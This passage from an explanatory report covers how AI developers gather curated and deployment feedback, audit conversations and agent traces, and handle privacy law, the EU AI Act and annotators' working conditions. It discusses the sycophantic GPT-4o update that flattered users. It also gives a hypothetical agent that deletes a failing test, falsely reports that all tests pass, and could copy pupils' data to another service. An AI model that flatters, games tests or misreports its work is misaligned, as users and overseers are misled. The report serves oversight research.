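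In October 2025, OpenAI released a further update after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies to people in distress that fell short of its standards. The company had chosen experts define a good reply, which is closer to curated feedback than to counting users' reactions.

Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, describes a study from the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies concern serious harm to vulnerable people, so a model could do well on them and still flatter users in everyday tasks, for example by telling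 a programmer that faulty code looks fine.

Commercial pressure to please users has continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI defends return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. They often are, but the sycophantic update showed that return visits can also rise when the chatbot flatters people.

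OpenAI still trains part of the ChatGPT system on users' reactions. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides whether the fast model or the slower reasoning model should answer a message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include users switching models, their preferences between replies and measured correctness. Measuring correctness should help when people prefer a quick, agreeable answer to a careful one, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight it gets. In the system card, OpenAI lists information from users among the chat models' training data but doesn't explain what role thumbs ratings now play.

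## How organisations collect, check and use both kinds

Companies now disclose very little about their annotation, so the fullest accounts of curated training data come from Meta's reports on two older Llama models and from NVIDIA, which released its HelpSteer3 data in 2025. For deployment feedback, most of the guidance comes from consultants and from firms that sell monitoring software. They base it on work with clients rather than controlled comparisons, and the software firms have a commercial interest in what they recommend.

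### Writing the guidelines

NVIDIA published its instructions to annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then said which of two replies they preferred. The scores for language and length only describe a reply, so annotators could record that an answer was long without calling it bad. NVIDIA defined every point on each scale. For example, a 4 for correctness allowed a little missing information but nothing misleading. NVIDIA also set rules for awkward cases. If a user wrote in Chinese, annotators took two points off for clarity when the model answered in English and four when it answered in Japanese. The deduction for English was smaller because NVIDIA assumed that users could read it.

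Annotators had to skip unsafe requests, requests containing real personal details, and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Excluding requests for advice stops unqualified people from judging a diagnosis, but it also removes many of the requests where a pleasing answer and a useful one are most likely to differ. A developer who trains on this dataset therefore has to get judgements about such advice elsewhere.

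Other developers have written much less. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic mostly let its early crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit, hoping for more varied data. OpenAI kept revising its InstructGPT guidelines as the project went on. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide that Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar based on questions from their courses, says that people find out what they want from a system partly by reading its replies, which is a reason to expect such revisions. Husain and Shankar recommend making open-ended notes on real examples before writing detailed criteria, since reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. Their advice is about testing products, but it would suit a pilot batch of training data too. When guidelines change during a project, early and late labels follow different rules, so the developer should record which version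 applied to each label.

### Recruiting and testing annotators

NVIDIA hired more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and coding questions went to people who had worked as software engineers. A question like the one about the exam-marks function would therefore have reached someone able to spot the crash.

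Some projects also test candidates. *PLLuM* (2025) describes how a Polish consortium recruited annotators for its language models. Candidates completed sample tasks and then training, and only those who agreed often enough with expert labels moved on to live work. For *HPSv3* (2025), which concerns preferences between images, annotators had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time, while someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs would pass only about 63% of the time. The test therefore excludes guessers but also many competent people, and it selects for the artists' taste.

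Whether a developer should reject annotators who disagree with its answers depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles they might have: extension, evidence and authority. If annotators only extend the developer's own judgement to more examples, the developer can reasonably reject those who disagree. If they have some authority to decide how a model should behave, the same test excludes people for their opinions. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic screened its early crowdworkers mainly by how much work they did and didn't remove anyone for disagreeing. That approach preserves unusual opinions but also lets careless work through.

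### Choosing prompts and generating replies

A random draw from a log would mostly contain the most common requests. NVIDIA used stratified sampling, dividing the pool into groups and drawing from each. It grouped prompts by language in one source and by topic and complexity in another. OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the InstructGPT prompts and limited how many could come from any one customer.

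For Llama 2, its 2023 model, Meta instead had annotators write the prompts themselves, which produces fresh material. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies, since they may favour a reply that agrees with them. But giving the two jobs to different people makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

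Meta drew the two replies from different variants of its chat model and varied how random their wording was, so that annotators would have a real choice (*Llama 2*, 2023). Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of replies from the latest version to keep the data on-policy. NVIDIA used replies from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. That suits a public dataset, but the replies would be off-policy for a company training its own model.

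### Labels, checks and disputes

Three to five people independently judged each of NVIDIA's pairs of replies. They chose from six options, ranging from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. They could also say that neither reply was valid. They gave a short reason for their judgement, and could search the web but not use a chatbot.

NVIDIA then settled disagreements with a fixed rule. It dropped every pair that anyone had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest to one another. If those differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair; otherwise, it averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five programmers compare the blunt and soft replies about the exam marks on a scale from −3 (the blunt one is much better) to 3 (the soft one is much better), and their scores are −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The three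 closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67, so the final label is −2, meaning the blunt reply is "better". This label does not reflect the scores of the two programmers who preferred the soft reply.

After this filtering, NVIDIA measured agreement of 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. NVIDIA credits part of this to the filtering, so the figure isn't comparable with agreement on raw labels. The small team of doctoral students who labelled the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025) also discarded samples, removing 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators couldn't agree on a winner, or 38% in total.

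A developer can also check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some answers aren't preferences, because people will answer questions they have no opinion on. When they filtered out the most inconsistent annotators in existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Checking for consistency seems fairer than checking for agreement with the group, because someone with a firm minority opinion can pass. But when filtering changes the data this much, the choice of cutoff partly determines what the model learns.

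Developers can check annotators' work as they label by mixing in items whose answers are already known. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists this among the usual methods, along with retraining annotators or removing poor labels when quality falls, but cautions that preference questions often have no true answer. Known-answer items should therefore test facts, such as whether a function crashes, rather than tone.

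To resolve disputes, the hamel.dev guide recommends that annotators label the same examples separately, then work out which part of the criteria led them to different answers. They add a rule or an example and relabel the affected items. An expert decides any remaining disputes and records the reason. In the exam-marks case, the annotators might agree to judge every reply as if the user were about to run the code. This process works well when the instructions were unclear, but when annotators want different things, it replaces their preferences with the expert's.

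### Ordering the next batch

In the typical six-week contract that Lambert describes, the buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks correcting misunderstandings about the task, and by the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. The buyer needs working training and testing software on the first day, because without it the buyer can't tell the vendor what to change until most of the data has arrived. Buyers also need to book specialists in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

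Meta's older reports show how test results can guide data purchases. For Llama 2, Meta bought 14 weekly batches with over 1.4 million comparisons in total, and set aside 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. The reward model for helpfulness picked the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible. Its accuracy was still rising as Meta added data, which was a reason to buy more. Meta also found that models trained on data from different vendors could differ markedly, so it checked the data it received.

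Meta stopped collecting human-written demonstrations after 27,540. When its team compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often as good, so Meta shifted its effort to collecting people's judgements of which model answers were better.

For Llama 3, Meta repeated the process six times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators could now improve the reply they had chosen, so some prompts had three ranked replies. Meta trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, which kept the DPO data close to on-policy.

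### Recording what happens in the product

To collect feedback on deployed behaviour, an organisation first needs to log enough about each conversation to investigate a later complaint. *Build AI agent evals from production conversations*, a guide from the software-monitoring company Sentry, has developers store each conversation with the model's name, the cost and every tool call. The log should also include the exact version of the model and its system prompt. While OpenAI was withdrawing its sycophantic update, ChatGPT users could be talking to either of two models, so a thumbs-down logged with only a date would have been almost useless. Recording the version also lets developers exclude feedback on a withdrawn model from later training.

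Many dissatisfied users leave without giving feedback, as Langfuse (2026), another monitoring company, points out in a post on live products. The post describes one easy substitute for that feedback. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said that his team charts how often users swear. A sudden rise probably means that something broke, though some of those users will be swearing at their own code. The measure also can't detect flattery, because a user whom the agent has flattered has no reason to swear.

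The developer should remove personal data before staff read a conversation, and preferably before storing it. The hamel.dev guide warns that automatic tools miss some of this data and that editing can remove the fault under review. In the marks file, replacing pupils' names does no harm, but if the tool also fills the empty list with a placeholder, the function no longer crashes, which hides the fault. If staff are not allowed to read any conversations, the guide suggests finding customers who agree to share theirs, or asking experts who already have access to do the review. It treats invented conversations as a last resort because they can't show how often a fault occurs in real use.

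### Choosing which conversations to read

A reviewer who reads only complaints finds only the problems that users noticed and bothered to report. Searching for unusual conversations, such as very long ones or ones with repeated attempts, finds some of the others. An automatic classifier can check every conversation, but it is better at finding faults that staff have already described. The hamel.dev guide recommends combining such methods and including some randomly chosen conversations in every batch. These have to come from the full set of conversations, most of which have no rating.

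Only the random part can show how common a fault is. Suppose a company draws 400 conversations at random and finds a serious failure in four, or 1%. The usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{400}} \approx 0.0098$$

or about one percentage point either way. With so few failures this formula is only approximate, and an exact calculation gives a range of about 0.3% to 2.5%. At ten minutes each, the 400 conversations take about 67 hours to read. Halving the margin would take 1,600 conversations and 267 hours.

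Now suppose that 2% of the product's conversations are in Portuguese. The audit will include about eight of them. If the assistant fails in 10% of Portuguese conversations, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight shows a failure. The overall failure rate could still be 1% if the assistant fails in about 0.8% of other conversations. The company should draw a separate sample of, say, 200 more Portuguese conversations. Reviewing them would take another 33 hours and would measure the Portuguese failure rate to within about four percentage points.

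The company needs to weight the two samples when it combines them. Pooling all 600 conversations would give an expected failure rate of 4%, because Portuguese conversations make up a third of the sample. Giving the Portuguese rate a weight of 2% and the other rate a weight of 98% brings the estimate back to 1%.

An AI judge can read far more conversations than people can, but when failures are rare, many of its flags are false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of good conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations with a 1% failure rate, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good conversations. About 14% of the flagged conversations are failures, and checking all 575 takes about 96 hours. Using a judge this way is good for collecting examples of a known fault, but it takes longer than the audit and still misses 20 failures.

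### Reading and sorting

For each conversation, Langfuse (2026) recommends recording a pass or a fail and a short note on what went wrong. Reviewers then group the notes by kind of failure, and the company decides whether to ignore, monitor or fix each kind. Langfuse guesses that in the early stages about 80% of the value comes from a person looking at the data. The hamel.dev guide also recommends starting with human review. It says reviewers should annotate at least 30 conversations before an AI system suggests any problems, because its suggestions can bias what they notice. An AI tool might also group "the app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", although they need different fixes.

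The guide recommends pass or fail over a five-point scale because people use the middle of a scale to avoid deciding. A pass should mean the reply was correct, whether or not the user seemed satisfied. For the exam-marks function, reviewers should pass a reply only if it would have prevented the crash on the school's marks page.

### What one complaint can become

Suppose the assistant had told the programmer that his function was ready, and weeks later he complained that the marks page had crashed for a class with no results. Staff would find the conversation, identify the model version, remove the pupils' details and ask the current model the same question several times. If it still missed the bug, they could use the complaint in three ways.

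| Use | When it fits | What staff produce | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test item | The model broke an existing rule and a later version might do so again | The function, the question and a condition for passing: the reply must say that an empty list causes a crash | A model that warns about everything would pass, so the test also needs a sound function |
| Curated example | The model often fails on requests like this one | A set of similar prompts, with fresh replies from the current model for annotators to compare | Training on the test item itself, after which a pass means little |
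| Change to the behaviour document | The rules don't cover the case or contradict each other | A new or clearer rule, which also goes into the annotators' guidelines | Making a general rule out of one unusual case |

Staff can use the same complaint in more than one way, as long as they keep the test item out of the training data. They also have to decide what the right answer would have been, because a log records only what the assistant said. Sentry's instructions present exported conversations as a "ground-truth test set", but if staff copied the original conversation into the tests unchanged, the false assurance would become the expected answer.

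When OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in early 2025, it said that lessons from deployment had helped shape the text and that it planned to keep adding cases from real use to the difficult prompts on which it tests its models. It hasn't published a complaint together with the rule or test that resulted, so outsiders can't judge how often users' reports lead to new rules or tests.

### Release, monitoring and rollback

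The hamel.dev guide recommends running a small, carefully chosen set of tests before every release, often 100 examples or more, and using plain code to check as many of them as possible. A program can check that a contact exists in a database more cheaply and reliably than an AI judge can. Teams add examples to this set for each new fault they find in live use. Expensive tests that the model always passes should run less often, unless a failure would be very serious.

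A developer can then release the new version to a small share of users first. The smaller the share, the more likely the trial is to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in a thousand, a stage with 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case, but a person or an automated check still has to recognise it. A trial that lasts a few days will usually miss faults that take weeks to appear, like the crash on the marks page.

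Husain and Shankar suggest that, after release, organisations investigate when the lower end of the failure rate's margin of error exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 2% and monthly samples of 400, a measured rate of 4% would prompt an investigation because its lower end is 2.1%, but a rate of 3% would not because its lower end is 1.3%. This rule avoids investigating chance variation, which is sensible for problems like clumsy formatting. For advice that could injure someone, it would be safer to investigate as soon as the upper end exceeds the limit.

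To roll back a model, the developer must have kept the previous model and its system prompt ready to use, and must know that version's faults, because they will return with it.

How often organisations carry out reviews varies widely. Arize, which sells monitoring software, advises a brief daily check of live conversations and a weekly session to analyse errors.

| Work | Amount or interval | Status |
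|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for *Llama 2* | 14 weekly batches of about 100,000 | Documented; history (2023) |
| Post-training of Llama 3 | Six rounds, each with new comparisons | Documented; history (2024) |
| Smaller contract with a data vendor | About $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks | Lambert's account of a typical case |
| New versions of Cursor's Composer | As often as every five hours | Documented (2026) |
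| Review of product conversations | At least 100 every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between | Recommended by hamel.dev |
| Check of a live product | Briefly every day, at length every week | Recommended by Arize |
| Labels to build and check one AI judge | 100 to 200 for each kind of failure | Recommended by hamel.dev |

If new versions came out as often as Cursor's, 14 people would have to read without a break to finish the 67-hour audit before the next one. With releases this frequent, automatic tests have to do most of the checking, and human audits can only find faults in versions that users may already have stopped using.

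### Who decides when scores and reviewers disagree

In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that OpenAI's checks before a release produce hundreds of signals. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it trusted good scores over its expert testers' doubts. It has since promised that such doubts can block a release.

Interconnects explains why the original decision was tempting. Odd versions of a model are common during development, and testers struggle to say exactly what is wrong with one, or even to be sure that anything is. If managers stopped every release that someone disliked, they would release very little.

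Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot, the final say on quality. Large companies and those serving several cultures may need more than one. Appointing an expert settles who decides what counts as a failure, but an expert who can only write reports would not have stopped the April update. The company also has to decide, before it sees any results, who can hold back a release and who can overrule that person.

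A test can often show whether a suspected problem is real. If reviewers suspect that a new coding assistant praises faulty work, staff can give 100 faulty functions to both the old and new versions. If the old version identifies the fault in 90 and the new one in 75, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking the 200 replies by hand takes about 33 hours, which is a short delay for a product with millions of users.

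If no such test is ready in time, the decision should depend on what the doubt is about. Users can judge speed and layout for themselves, so an A/B test should count for more than an expert's taste on those questions. If reviewers suspect flattery, a higher approval score can't resolve their concern, because the score would be expected to rise whether the model had become more useful or merely more agreeable. The reviewers' judgment should then prevail until someone has checked whether the model is flattering users.

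### Reviewing the work of agents

A chatbot user can react to every reply, but an agent may work for an hour and then present a summary, so its user reacts once, to a small part of what happened. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to build the whole marks website. At its fortieth action, the test with an empty class fails, and the agent then deletes the test. When it finishes, it reports that all tests pass, and he gives it a thumbs-up. A reviewer who saw only the summary would also approve.

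Reviewers therefore have to read the trace, the complete record of messages, commands and results. The reviewing tool should show the conversation first and hide each command's output until someone needs it. Because one error tends to cause others, the hamel.dev guide recommends looking for the first one. In the example, the first failure is the function that can't handle an empty list. A reviewer who stopped there would miss the second and more worrying failure, the deleted test, and with it the agent's concealment. For agents, it seems better to note every independent failure, which the guide allows when there is time.

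The guide also advises experts to judge outcomes. They should check whether the customer has an appointment and leave engineers to check whether the booking command ran. For the marks website, a reviewer would open the page for a class with no results. This catches false reports of success. But an agent can reach the right outcome in an unacceptable way, such as by copying pupils' addresses to another service, so someone also has to check its actions.

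Reading the records is slow. If each one takes an hour, the audit of 400 takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. A sample of 100 takes only 100 hours but reveals much less, because even if reviewers find no failures in it, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Simple programs can search every record for known warning signs, such as a deleted test or a command that suppresses error messages, and pass the matching records to people.

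For records too long to read, the guide suggests a tool that extracts the relevant evidence and links each piece to its place in the original. It says an expert should validate what the tool extracts. If the tool is itself a language model, reviewers again see only the part of what happened that a model selected. Reading a few randomly chosen records in full is slow, but it would show reviewers what the tool leaves out.

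## Consent, privacy and legal duties

Staff who read a conversation, or train a model on it, are usually handling personal data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each purpose, and consent is one of six. A contract with the user covers what the company must do to provide the service, such as sending a programmer's code to the model. Legitimate interests can cover uses that serve the company's own purposes, without asking first. The company must show that its interest is lawful, that it needs the data, and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own, and the person has a right to object.

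Developers rely mainly on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives this basis for improving models with people's chats, and Google asks for consent only for certain uses, such as training on voice recordings. Meta's *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* gives the same basis for the EU and the UK, and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists improving its products among the company's legitimate interests. A European user's chats can therefore become training data without the user's agreement.

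Critics dispute this use of the law. The Vienna-based group noyb complained to several national regulators about Meta's training plans. According to Fortune (2025), Meta replied that a panel of EU regulators had affirmed that its approach met its legal obligations. But in its December 2024 opinion, the panel accepted only that legitimate interests can justify training, and left regulators to judge each case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. A court might weigh the interests differently for private conversations, which people don't expect strangers to read.

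The user also can't consent for other people whose information appears in the conversation. If the programmer pastes in a marks file with pupils' names, the pupils haven't consented. Since a correction in March 2026, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) has stated that Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. This means one friend can make another's messages available for training.

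The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company's own terms matter more there. State laws add some rights, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission warned that quietly changing terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. The study covers the companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices, and several companies have since changed their terms.

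### What the four companies' terms allow

Anthropic made the largest change to its terms on training with users' conversations. Previously, it trained on conversations only if its safety systems had flagged them or if users had submitted them as feedback or otherwise opted in, according to Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*. heise online's *Opt-out required* says this had set the company apart from its competitors. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue. For those who agreed, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation could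 make it available for training.

Anthropic presents training on users' conversations as a choice, while Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026) groups Claude with the products that do so unless users opt out. A user who clicks through the screen offering this choice to get back to work may not have made a real decision, though Anthropic did at least ask everyone.

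Google's Keep Activity setting required people who wanted to keep their chat history to allow training as well. Google's *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app*, from November 2026, announces separate settings for the two. It also announces that Google will keep chats for around two months when history is off, up from 72 hours. Google attributes the longer period to safety and security, but according to Clubic's *Gemini gardera vos chats temporaires deux mois au lieu de 72 h*, it didn't explain to TechCrunch why it needed twenty times as long.

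The table shows the consumer terms as of November 2026, with business customers in the last row.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Training on for Free, Plus and Pro | Users choose in a pop-up or at sign-up; on unless they decline | On for adults; separate training setting being introduced | On |
| Opt-out | A switch, for new conversations; chat history stays | A switch; past chats also stay out of future training | A switch | Objection form in the EU and UK; none in the US |
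| Retention | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years if the user allows training; deleted chats go within 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | No single fixed period; decided case by case |
| Rated conversations | The whole conversation may go into training, even after an opt-out | The whole conversation kept for up to five years, and may go into training | The rating and the last 24 hours of chats, even with activity off | Feedback to Meta's AI is among the data Meta collects |
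| Business customers | Excluded unless they opt in | Excluded by default, except for chats that users rate or report | Separate terms; an administrator controls the settings | Meta has said it may use what people share with a business |

Most of the entries come from the companies' own pages. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* describes OpenAI's deletion rule, whose exceptions include data that OpenAI has already separated from the user's identity. Engadget reports that Meta offers no opt-out in the United States. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes the feedback that Facebook's policy covers.

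Most users probably don't realise how much a rating can share. If the programmer has opted out of training but presses thumbs-down on the blunt reply, he may release the whole conversation for training, including any marks file he pasted in. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* mentions this in the last answer on the page. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. These measures protect the programmer better than the pupils, whose names are in the conversation itself.

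Opting out doesn't stop every use of a user's conversations. Anthropic may train its safety models on conversations that its systems have flagged. OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, and OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts during those sessions even when the user has switched training off. Google still has people review some chats for safety.

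Retaining data is also separate from training on it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep business customers' traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days to guard against cyberattacks. CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reports that Anthropic later planned to let those customers keep the data on their own cloud systems. Neither arrangement gives Anthropic permission to train on the data.

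### Whose feedback remains

Opt-outs change whose feedback is used in training. In an invented example, a coding assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month, 4,000 of them with users who have opted out.

| | Users who allow training | Users who opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Conversations where the assistant failed | 300 (5%) | 400 (10%) |
| Conversations the developer may train on | 6,000 | 112 that users rated |
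| Failures among those | 300 (5%) | 40 (36%) |

The true failure rate is 7%, but the rate in the data available for training is 5.6%. The 36% also overstates how often the assistant failed the users who opted out, because of the selection bias described earlier.

The effect on implicit feedback worries me less for its size than for its direction.

When people have opted out, their follow-up messages and rephrased requests reach training only if they also press a rating button. Training therefore includes a user who enjoyed being flattered and pressed thumbs-up, but leaves out one who came back to report a crash without rating the reply. This makes training depend more on how people felt when they rated a reply and less on what they did afterwards.

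By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, and Anthropic excludes similar services. If the programmer's school had bought such accounts, the conversation about the crashed marks page would normally stay out of training. Work of this kind often has a checkable result, so developers lose some of their most useful feedback, although customers have good reason to insist on the exclusion.

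Developers can fill part of the gap by asking permission. Organisations that use OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other software, can choose for each project whether to share feedback, test data or whole inputs and outputs. The organisations that agree may still differ from those that refuse. Developers can also recruit teachers and programmers as annotators to judge similar tasks. Employers need to warn staff about the rating buttons. The business-customer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may train on chats when someone reports feedback through these buttons.

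### Why deletion doesn't undo training

Deleting a conversation keeps it out of later training runs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the data remain in models already trained and runs already in progress.

A model with a single weight shows why. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a target set by one record. Anna's record has a target of 4, so the weight moves to 2. Ben's has a target of 0, so the weight moves back to 1. Deleting Anna's record now leaves the weight at 1, but it would have been 0 if the developer had never used her record. Subtracting the 2 that her step added would give −1, which is also wrong, because the size of Ben's step depended on where Anna's had left the weight. A language model has billions of weights and goes through many thousands of training steps.

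The reliable way to remove the influence of Anna's record is to return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the record, then repeat the later training without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that reduces the retraining needed. It trains separate models on separate portions of the data and combines their predictions, so a deletion affects only one model. This method is hard to apply to a single large language model. Faster methods adjust the finished weights to approximate the result of retraining, but it is difficult to verify that they have removed a record's influence.

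Feedback can also have effects beyond the original record. A thumbs-down may have helped train a reward model, whose scores were then used to train the language model. Retraining the reward model without that thumbs-down would leave the language model unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that people's rights over training data are limited and that acting on their requests is complex. Regulators can require more than individuals can. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete users' photos and the models it had built from them.

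### Duties under the EU AI Act

Privacy law limits what developers may do with feedback, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires some developers to collect it. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess students, screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A product sold for marking exam essays is high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because a teacher asks it about an essay.

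Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to have a documented plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers (the organisations using the system, such as schools) or from other sources. A thumbs-down button alone would probably not suffice, because the provider would learn only what users chose to report.

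Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose the essay marker suggests a mark, the teacher can change it, and the system learns from the final mark. If the system marks pupils who write in a second language too low, and busy teachers leave most suggestions unchanged, it will learn from its own biased marks as if they were the teachers' judgement. The provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loop that remains. The provider could have teachers mark a random sample of essays without seeing the suggestions, then compare the two sets of marks, though the Act doesn't require this check.

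Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Providers of educational systems carry out this assessment themselves. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

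A provider could therefore update an essay marker as often as Cursor updates Composer, as long as the changes stay within the limits it documented. The provider might specify which weights will change, which data will change them and how closely the marks must still match examiners' marks. If it later used the system to detect cheating, it would need a new assessment. This gives developers a reason to set the limits of continual learning before they start, although a loosely written plan could permit almost any change.

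None of these high-risk duties is fully in force yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Collecting reports and training on them

American guidance on the same subject is voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations give users and affected communities ways to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and include this feedback in their evaluations. It also recommends plans for monitoring deployed systems, overriding them and responding to incidents.

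Rating buttons collect feedback only from users, so they can miss harm to other people in affected communities. For example, a pupil whose essay gets an unfair mark may never have opened the marking software, while the teacher who used it may be pleased that it saved an evening's work. A reporting channel for pupils would catch a harm that the teacher's ratings miss.

A duty to collect such reports doesn't permit a provider to train on them, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. If a pupil complains about a mark, the provider can rely on its legal duty to record the complaint and investigate the system. Training a new model on the pupil's essay is a different purpose, so the provider needs a separate legal basis, and the new use must be compatible with the reason it collected the data. NIST's guidance doesn't give an organisation any right to people's data.

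Even without permission to train on the pupil's essay, the provider can use the complaint to decide what to test and which new essays to commission.

### Annotators' pay and conditions

When an organisation commissions data, the question of consent concerns the annotators. They have agreed to do the work, but some knew little about what it would involve and had little power to refuse.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. They earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A union, the Communications Workers of America, and a campaign group, TechEquity, ran the survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer, so the figures may not represent the whole workforce.

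*How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (The Guardian, 2025) describes the working conditions of people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. It reports that general raters start at $16 an hour. One rater told the newspaper that she had no warning she would have to review violent and sexual material, and that the time allowed for her tasks fell from 30 minutes to 15 or less. A rater who has to check a long answer that quickly may well end up judging how convincing it sounds rather than whether it is correct.

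*Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, in Wired (2025), reports that GlobalLogic paid its own specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other firms received $18 to $22 for the same work. More than 200 raters were laid off in at least two rounds. Google told Wired that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their employees' conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers. It told The Guardian that the ratings help measure its systems but don't directly affect its models.

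TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) describes the best-known case of exposure to disturbing material. Workers at the outsourcing company Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, although OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Some told TIME that the work had scarred them mentally. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and had access to counselling, and OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support.

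In January 2025, workers sued Scale AI in California, alleging psychological harm from tasks involving violence and suicide. Scale said it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes. Annotators can use this option to opt out freely only if they don't lose pay or future work by refusing a task.
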